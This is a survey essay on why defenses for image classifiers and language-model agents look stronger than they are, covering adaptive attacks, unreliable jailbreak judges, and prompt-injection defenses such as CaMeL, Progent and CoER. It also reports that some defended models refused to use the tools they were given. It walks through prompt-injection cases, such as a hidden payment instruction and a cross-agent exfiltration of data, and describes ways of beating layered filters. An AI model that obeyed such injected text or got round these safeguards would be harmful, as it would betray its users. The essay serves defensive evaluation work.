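Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with its developers' public code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. But when they applied Zimmermann and colleagues' check, the original attack found only 60% of the adversarial examples that were guaranteed to exist. The random noise and the rule for combining layers were both hiding useful gradients. Using only existing techniques, the team ran a longer attack, averaged gradients over the randomness, and computed them on a version of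 the model that averaged its layers. Robust accuracy dropped to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each.

The first version of this re-test was wrong. It ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, and it reported robustness near zero. Fort (2025) describes finding the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected it. Fort also reports a preliminary robustness figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense that Zhang and colleagues did not test. To avoid such errors, Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

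### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that language models have made an old problem worse. Their ICML 2026 paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, bases this argument on three difficulties.

The problems are less clearly defined for language models, because harmfulness has no formal definition and an attacker may even retrain an open model. If any harmful output counted as a successful attack, asking the model to repeat harmful text the user had just supplied would count too, though it reveals no real weakness.

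Automated attacks are harder to build for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can follow the gradients of an image classifier's loss, but there is no comparable loss function for harmfulness. Automated attacks therefore optimize for a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, and the model may still go on to refuse. Some image defenses are mathematically guaranteed to withstand all changes up to a certain size, but defenders have not found a similarly useful way to limit changes to text.

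Finally, results are harder to evaluate. Testers must judge free text and measure whether a defense has made the model less useful across a wide range of tasks. Companies update closed models without notice, so a second team may be unable to test the same system.

The argument about definitions is weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues themselves say the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, and AgentDojo can use ordinary code to check whether an agent sent money to the attacker. The attacker's freedom to write any text remains a problem in both.

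They also discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always hard. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because some information should never appear in a reply, whatever the context. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack in typical cases, but say most still fail in the worst case. That concession makes the subtitle sound too strong. Their more modest practical advice is that researchers should separate work that exposes real dangers from work that aims at scientific understanding, and use narrow, well-defined problems for the second kind.

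Beyer and colleagues show how much the success of even an ordinary attack depends on small technical choices. They ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different but reasonable settings for formatting, numerical precision and the tokens the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible space character lowered the success rate by 28%. Choices like these could make one defense look better or worse than another.

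Automatic judges add more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the attack success rates measured by the judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges and notes that they use different definitions of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many claims about which system is safer are based on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

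*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 replies that one judge had marked as harmful. The raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful. (The paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average. One attack tries up to 10,000 variants of a request, which creates many chances for a judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. On one model, this attack appeared to be the strongest tested, but it was the weakest after correction for these false alarms.

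These results probably overstate how often judges err on ordinary replies, since every harmless reply in the sample had already been marked harmful by one judge. The study also can't show how often judges miss harmful replies, because nobody rated the replies marked as safe. False alarms make a defense look weaker, so they can't explain why so many defense papers first reported attack success rates near zero.

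Sampling error and technical noise cannot explain the largest failures either. They matter when two defenses differ by ten points, but they are too small to account for a rise in attack success from near zero to above 90%, which occurred for several of the twelve defenses in the 2025 study.

### No AutoAttack for language models

Image researchers have AutoAttack as a common minimum test. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) say in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* that no equivalent exists for jailbreaks. Such a test would have to work without access to the model's internals, apply to any combination of defenses and be efficient enough to run often. They found no existing method that met all three requirements.

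One proposed candidate is a language model trained to write attacks that a judge scores as harmful. It did considerably better than earlier methods, even against a circuit-breaker model with an added detector, without being adapted to each defense. But a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so researchers would need to check its successes separately.

In the 2024 case, a tailored attack did far more damage than AutoAttack. This casts doubt on Limbach and colleagues' claim that standard attacks such as AutoAttack "largely resolved" the testing problem for image classifiers. A standard jailbreak test would still help catch weak defenses early and compare results between papers.

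### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini used the history of image defenses to give a similar warning to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve, such as telling a cat from guacamole.

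Carlini used a defense from a leading security conference to illustrate the state of testing. Its classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under the developers' own attack, accuracy on the tested images rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%. The rise to 100% should have warned the developers that their gradients were misleading.

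The best defenses did not reassure Carlini either. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been rising steadily. If that trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% a few years later, but progress leveled off.

Alignment researchers face a harder task, Carlini said, because they can't write down a formula for what a model must never do. They may end up with many defenses and no way to tell which ones work. Someone in the audience asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it offers an attacker fewer possible inputs. Carlini thought it might, but replied that this would not help if nobody could verify the defense. For an image defense, Carlini claimed to be able to give a verdict in two days, and doubted that anyone could do so for a language model. (Carlini was also one of the people behind the first, faulty re-test of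 *Ensemble everything everywhere*, so even image defenses can take longer.)

The talk also explains why worst-case tests matter to people who worry more about accidents than attackers. If someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot, the model is unlikely to misbehave by chance. This reasoning is sound only if the person searched well, and a failed attack often means they did not. Carlini advised choosing safety problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

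### Cost, incentives and selection

There is good evidence that the mistake came back in part because strong attacks take so much computation. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 model runs for a single prompt with GCG at its usual settings, and a test of DiffPure can take days. Researchers with limited computing power have to choose between running a strong attack on a few examples and a weak one on many. The strong attack is usually better for finding out whether a defense works at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only 50 requests to show that R2D2 could be broken every time.

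Some developers, however, could probably have found serious weaknesses in their defenses with modest resources. AutoDojo got past PIGuard on a small budget, and the search attack in the 2025 study usually needed few queries against spotlighting.

Publication incentives may also play a part. A developer who breaks their own defense may have nothing left to publish, while one who stops testing early can report a high score. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences. Each had at least one of nine common faults, such as possible overlap between training and test data or an unclear model version, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults present. Peer review therefore lets many problems through, but the study does not establish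 why they arose, and none of the nine faults was the lack of an adaptive attack.

Work on image defenses also suggests that better incentives would not be enough. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, even though nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks.

Published results could make defenses look weaker than they are, because a broken defense makes a more interesting paper than one that survives. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, studied defenses that stronger attacks could break, so their result of 11 out of 13 concerns why broken defenses had looked strong, not how often defenses fail.

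The best evidence against selection as the main explanation is a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. Of the nine defenses at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, they examined all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The later studies of thirteen image defenses and twelve language-model defenses are weaker evidence on this point because both teams chose their cases for variety.

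So nobody has an overall failure rate for language-model defenses like the one for that 2018 conference. Some defenses that withstand adaptive attacks do get published. In preliminary results from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacks on a defense that restricts an agent's actions succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted and 2.6% afterward.

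## Defenses that kept some protection under adaptive attack

The defenses that have held up best do not depend on recognizing known attacks. In some, developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training. Others rely on a mathematical proof or on ordinary code that the attacker's input cannot change. Each approach covers only certain attacks, and most make the system slower or less useful.

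### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which survived the 2018 tests, is still the standard defense for image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues' version chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

At each training step, the developer approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by running several steps of PGD against the current network. The developer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights so that the network classifies the resulting images correctly. The attacks therefore change as the network does. The developer uses several PGD steps because a network trained against single-step attacks often learns to make its gradients misleading instead of becoming robust.

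Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since ranked image defenses mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached the top of its CIFAR-10 ranking with 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That is roughly 30 points more than DiffPure keeps under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Much of the recent progress came from training classifiers on millions of extra images generated by diffusion models, rather than from using those models to purify inputs.

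Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise robust accuracy to a ceiling near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the attack's size limit alter what a picture seems to show.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. DiffPure's original evaluation showed that a network trained to resist limited changes to pixel values can fail almost completely when the attacker moves pixels instead. A developer can train on both kinds of change, but has to anticipate each one. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computation as standard training, and the network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

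### Certificates from random noise

A better attack could still lower the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Randomized smoothing rules this out within a certain distance of each image. The defense makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose this label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change while the attacker's change is shorter than

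$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one other label.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$ give $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 2.33$ and a certified radius of 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 2.7/255.

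No attack within the radius can refute the certificate, because the attacker can only move the center of the noise. Moving it by a distance $r$ can reduce the probability of the top label to no less than

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r < R$. This holds for every classifier, however irregular, and for every attack method, so misleading gradients make no difference. If an attack did succeed within the radius, either the code would have to contain an error or the estimate of $p$ would have to be wrong.

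A high $p$ is hard to get because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, largely solved this by placing a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier. They find the point in the diffusion process where the noise level matches $\sigma$, then use the denoiser to estimate the clean image in a single step. Neither model needs further training. On ImageNet, they certified 71% accuracy against changes of length up to 0.5, 14 percentage points better than any earlier method. However, a change of that length spread evenly over an ImageNet image moves each color value by only about a third of 1/255.

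DiffPure also combines noise with a denoiser, but its noise is far too weak for a certificate at the perturbation limit its developers tested. At $t^* = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on this scale, while a change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74. Certifying that distance would require $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to exceed 10, so fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³ could get the wrong label, a rate too low to verify by sampling.

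Sampling also accounts for most of the computation in smoothing. If the defender classifies $N$ noisy copies and all of them get the same label, then $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/N}$ with 99.9% confidence. For $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives a radius of 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000, so using 100 times as many copies extends the radius by only about half. Stronger noise also extends the radius, but it hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy.

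The certificate guarantees only that changes smaller than $R$ will not alter the label, which may itself be wrong. Slightly rotating a picture can easily produce a larger change. The method also carries over poorly to text, where the size of a change is hard to measure.

### CaMeL and plans made before reading

For language-model agents, the closest thing to a certificate is code that limits what outside text can influence. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides an agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data, and writes a short Python program for the task. The second model reads the outside data and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use tools.

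Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The planner's program opens the file, has the second model extract the amount and the recipient, and makes the payment. The bill might contain a hidden instruction to change the user's password. The second model may try to follow it, but the program has no step for changing a password, and the second model cannot add one.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the program that runs the plan can check these records against a security policy, for example to stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

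The design guarantees what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls its plan allows, and the plan is written without outside data. Outside data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs and corrupt the values the plan uses. If an attacker replaces the account number on the bill, CaMeL will carry out its plan and pay the attacker, unless a policy restricts who may receive money. An attacker can distort a summary in the same way.

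A guarantee about a design also depends on code that implements the design correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal model of agents like CaMeL and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. But Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the same work found that CaMeL's software misses some indirect influences. A value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined whether the program changed it.

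The guarantee fails when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained an injected instruction. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted data source lacks the guarantee.

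Their remedy sends outside data to the next agent through a separate channel that its planner cannot read. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defense, so the argument for the remedy rests much more on its design than on these figures.

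Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can take it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner foresaw the possibility. Stronger models plan better, which probably explains why they lost less.

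### Progent and limits on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read outside data and decide what to do next, but checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can restrict a tool to certain inputs, such as allowing Slack messages only to one named person. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so injected instructions cannot override them.

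Because each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs new permissions. One of those messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

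Progent cannot tell which of these requests is legitimate, but it can tell that both ask for more power. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow. Progent applies new rules $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements are true, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval from the user or through a setting the user has chosen. Only reductions in the agent's permissions can therefore happen without approval.

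On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues obtained this figure with a setting that approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore came from the quality of the rules the language model wrote, not from the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. The initial rules, which the model wrote from the user's request alone, already lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the extra work was modest on these tasks. AutoDojo's small-budget attack later did no better against Progent than the fixed attack had.

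Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect an agent's written answers or stop attacks that need only the tool calls the task requires. For example, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over other valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

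*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues) describes a case that is difficult for both Progent and CaMeL. A bill contains the real recipient's account number along with a false demand to pay a service fee into another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so neither permission to use the tool nor a record that the account number came from the bill distinguishes the real payment from the false one. As with the detectors, the defense would have to identify the correct account.

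SIEVE tries to reduce the drawbacks of rigid plans and rules. Code approves an action if it matches the expected plan and its details come from the expected source. Otherwise a language model weighs the evidence, and the system approves the action, blocks it or asks the user. Liang and colleagues report that 0.34% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, while the agent completed 87.63% of ordinary tasks. On AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks imitate information relevant to the task, 5.94% of attacks succeeded. But actions that code doesn't approve again depend on a language model's judgment, which an adaptive attacker can try to manipulate.

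### Training against attackers that adapt

Several teams in 2026 applied the idea behind adversarial training to prompt injection. RETA, the defense proposed in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trains on attacks generated by another model. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) go further by developing the attacks and the defended model together. The table gives the attack success rates that each defense's own developers reported.

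| Defense | Test | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETA on Qwen3-4B | Average of six adaptive attacks | 32.1% | 2.92% |
| RETA on Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six adaptive attacks | 14.2% | 3.75% |
| CoER on Qwen3.5-9B | Adaptive attacker from the same project | 41.3% | 0.2% |
| CoER on Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 as attacker, on AgentLAB | 37.4% | 14.1% |
| CoDeL on Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 36.4% | 4.2% |
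| CoDeL | AutoDojo | – | 8.1% |
| CoDeL | ASPI, another adaptive test | – | 12.4% |

An early experiment for RETA trained an attacker to find successful injections and used these to train the defender, but the attacker kept reusing two templates. The success rate of one unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore also rewards its attacker for strategies that differ from those it has already found.

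The defender learns to explain, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. The request is a fixed reference point because an attacker cannot change it by rewording an injection. Training rewards the defender for ignoring the injection, completing the user's task and giving a sound explanation. In some of the remaining failures, the defender wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but followed it anyway.

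The six adaptive attacks on RETA were black-box. Computing demands limited them to 40 AgentDojo cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. RETA's average attack success rates correspond to seven successes in 240 attempts on Qwen and nine in 240 on Llama. Meta SecAlign allowed 30 on Qwen and 12 on Llama in the same tests, so RETA's advantage is clear on Qwen but is only three cases on Llama. The most successful attack on RETA, a search method from the 2025 study of twelve defenses, succeeded in 7.5% of cases on Qwen.

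In CoER, the attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise the later ones after watching how the agent reacts. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker and defender against each other and against earlier versions of each other, so that the defender would not forget old attacks. After this stage alone, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time in their main test. They then had stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out tasks under attack by the trained attackers. Training the defender on the runs that were both safe and successful lowered the attack success rate to 0.2%.

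Some of this improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, since only 0.4% of the same attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 without any added defense. But the trained attackers also contributed, because the final rate was 9.0% when the demonstrations came from tasks with fixed attacks.

The low figure also depends on who attacks and how often. When four saved attackers each made two attempts, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also trained new attackers against the finished defender, and their success rate was only 0.59%. But all these attackers share the defender's base model. On AgentLAB, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the final training stage lowered the success rate only from 15.8% to 14.1%, although it had removed nearly all successful attacks in the project's own test. CoER seems to resist attackers like those it trained with much better than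 unfamiliar ones, although AgentLAB also uses different tasks.

CoDeL trains a defender against attacks whose effects appear late. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful goal became part of a plausible series of steps, while keeping the goal, the tool and the place of the injection the same. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a detector called TSGuard. In each round of CoDeL's training, a search program finds attacks that still work, favoring those whose effects take several steps to appear, and the defender trains on them. Over ten rounds, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%.

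CoDeL's training included neither of the adaptive tests, AutoDojo and ASPI. Attacks succeeded against CoDeL two to three times as often in these tests as under AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but less often than against Meta SecAlign, where the rates were 18.9% and 17.5%. Yang and colleagues ran both tests, which other researchers had designed.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the three teams appears to have published an adaptive attack on RETA, CoER or CoDeL. Yang and colleagues tested RETA with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and measured attack success rates of 11.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. RETA's developers had reported averages of 2.9% and 1.8% under fixed attacks. The two teams used different Qwen models and somewhat different tests, and Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival defense. The difference therefore does not refute the developers' results, but it shows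 how much RETA's results can vary between evaluations.

### What protection costs in ordinary work

As SecAlign's results on a larger model showed, a low attack success rate can hide a useless defense. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one model trained to resist jailbreaks let through only 2.4% of adaptive injections but completed just 7.6% of ordinary tasks. To avoid rewarding such a model, they measure how often the agent completes the user's task without also carrying out the attacker's. Over $N$ cases,

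$$\text{safe completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,(1-A_i),$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $A_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeds. Under adaptive attack, CoER raised safe completion from 39.6% to 76.2%.

In *The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026), Li and Zhao reported that defense training can make agents worse at ordinary tasks. They gave small models 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and checked whether the first action was valid, before the agent had seen any outside data. At later steps, they sometimes added attack-like phrases to the tool results.

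| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Models with StruQ mostly produced actions that the software could not read, while those with SecAlign often refused to use tools they had been given. The agent could try again after a failed action, and Llama with StruQ usually recovered, completing almost as many tasks as the undefended model. On 99% of tasks, Mistral with SecAlign kept failing until it ran out of steps.

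Li and Zhao's results do not support their broad conclusion that current defense training makes agents "fundamentally unreliable". Meta SecAlign, the most recent of the three defenses, did almost as well as the undefended Llama model. StruQ and SecAlign were designed for applications that answer a question about a piece of text, not for multi-step agents. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

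Results from the later defenses suggest that training can avoid much of the damage to ordinary task performance if it also rewards useful work. CoER raised ordinary task completion from 77.9% to 80.5%, and CoDeL raised it from 63.2% to 77.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. RETA lowered it by 1.1 points on Qwen and 3.1 on Llama, partly because the model sometimes rejected harmless data it needed. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for making progress on the user's task, CoDeL's completion rate under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and attack success rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

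## What the record implies for evaluating AI safety safeguards

Most of the defenses described so far were research projects, whereas AI companies usually protect a released model with several safeguards at once, including refusal training, filters on requests and replies, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also ban users and replace failed filters. The 2025 study of twelve defenses did not test monitoring or bans, so its attack success rates do not apply directly to such a service. But the mistakes that made research defenses look strong can also lead a company to overestimate its safeguards.

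### What a safeguard claim should state

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. Earlier cases suggest the minimum that any claim about a safeguard should state.

| A claim should state | An earlier case that shows why |
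|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | A search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% with it |
| What the attacker may spend | The attack on DataSentinel failed at first and began to work only partway through training |
| How many attempts the attacker gets | Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in the first round and 7.9% over 15 rounds |
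| How the tester judges success | Human raters found only 1,437 of 6,642 replies harmful after an automatic judge had marked them all as harmful |
| Who ran the test | Cygnet's developers reported 0% under automated attacks on text, while hired red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests |

The attacker's knowledge matters even if a company keeps its filters secret. Participants in the 2025 competition beat every challenge without being told which defense they faced. The attacker's budget should cover skill and time as well as computing power. The testers who broke Cygnet needed little time, but they were experienced.

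A successful attack can mean a single harmful reply or a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works on most harmful requests in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so companies often concentrate on universal jailbreaks. A model can occasionally give a harmful reply and still have no known universal jailbreak, so two careful testers using different definitions of success may report very different results for it.

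Outside testers have less reason than developers to stop early, but they can still make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did in their first re-test of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They may also know too little about the safeguards to attack them well. Anthropic has tried to solve this problem by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that legislation cover embedded evaluators of this kind as well as testing and auditing.

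A claim about a deployed safeguard also needs a date, because companies keep changing their filters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it on June 12 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic fixed the problem and restored access on July 1. Tests in early June and mid-July would therefore have examined different safeguards under the same model name.

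The same model can also have different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic gave trusted organizations access to Claude Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the safeguards. The GovAI report therefore recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model. It also recommends that companies report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, which would reveal when a filter looks strong because it refuses too much.

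In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, proposes an order for this work. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans further assessment after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to run a convenient test and then decide what it proved. But this order does not ensure that the tests are strong, because a developer could complete every step with a static test, much as a worthless image defense could satisfy the 2019 checklist.

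### Whether a safeguard can break, and at what cost

Researchers disagree about what these tests should establish. Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with ample computing power could break a defense at all. Others want to know how much effort a break takes and whether an attacker is likely to manage it.

The best argument for the first approach is that discovering an attack takes most of the effort. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the company blocks it. Discovery can also quickly become easier. AI agents can now devise attacks stronger than published ones, and *Claudini* (2026) argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for defenses. A test with a generous budget is less likely to go out of date, and it can refute a claim decisively with a single working attack.

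One reason to measure how much effort an attack takes is that nearly every safeguard can be broken. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Testing only whether a jailbreak existed would have given both models the same result. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly describes prompt injection as impossible to prevent in general but increasingly possible to block in specific cases.

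Extra effort also gives the company more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose each query in a search for a jailbreak carries a 1% risk of an account ban. An attacker who needs 46 queries will finish on one account 63% of the time, compared with 0.03% for one who needs 800. A filter that only slows attackers down may therefore still be valuable, because monitoring that misses most quick attacks can stop slow ones. This advantage shrinks if attackers can easily open new accounts, or can develop an attack on another model and transfer it.

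*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a person whose request one model refuses will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the least secure capable model available. This is a good reason to compare costs across companies, but it also limits how much one company's investment can reduce misuse overall.

Layered safeguards are harder to assess. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25%, but an attacker can look for requests that both miss. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STACK* by building a system that filtered both requests and replies. The filters reduced an existing attack's success rate on a set of catastrophic requests to 0%, but an attack designed for the layered system succeeded 71% of the time. Multiplying the filters'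 separate error rates would have given a badly misleading estimate.

Testing with a generous attack budget is better for deciding whether a new type of defense works. A generous budget is also the right assumption for open-weight models, because the developer can't ban users or replace a filter once people have downloaded the weights. For a monitored service, the amount of resources needed to break the safeguards is a better guide to the likely amount of misuse. But this measurement, like measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound, because someone may know an attack that needs fewer resources. Evaluators still have to search hard for attacks before the measurement is meaningful.

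### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block Claude from helping with the most dangerous weapons, have faced both kinds of test. Anthropic first released a model with them, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden types of content, and use a language model to generate many training examples from it. They then train one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. The second classifier checks each reply as Claude writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

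In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the filters. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for practical use, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, the new filters lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

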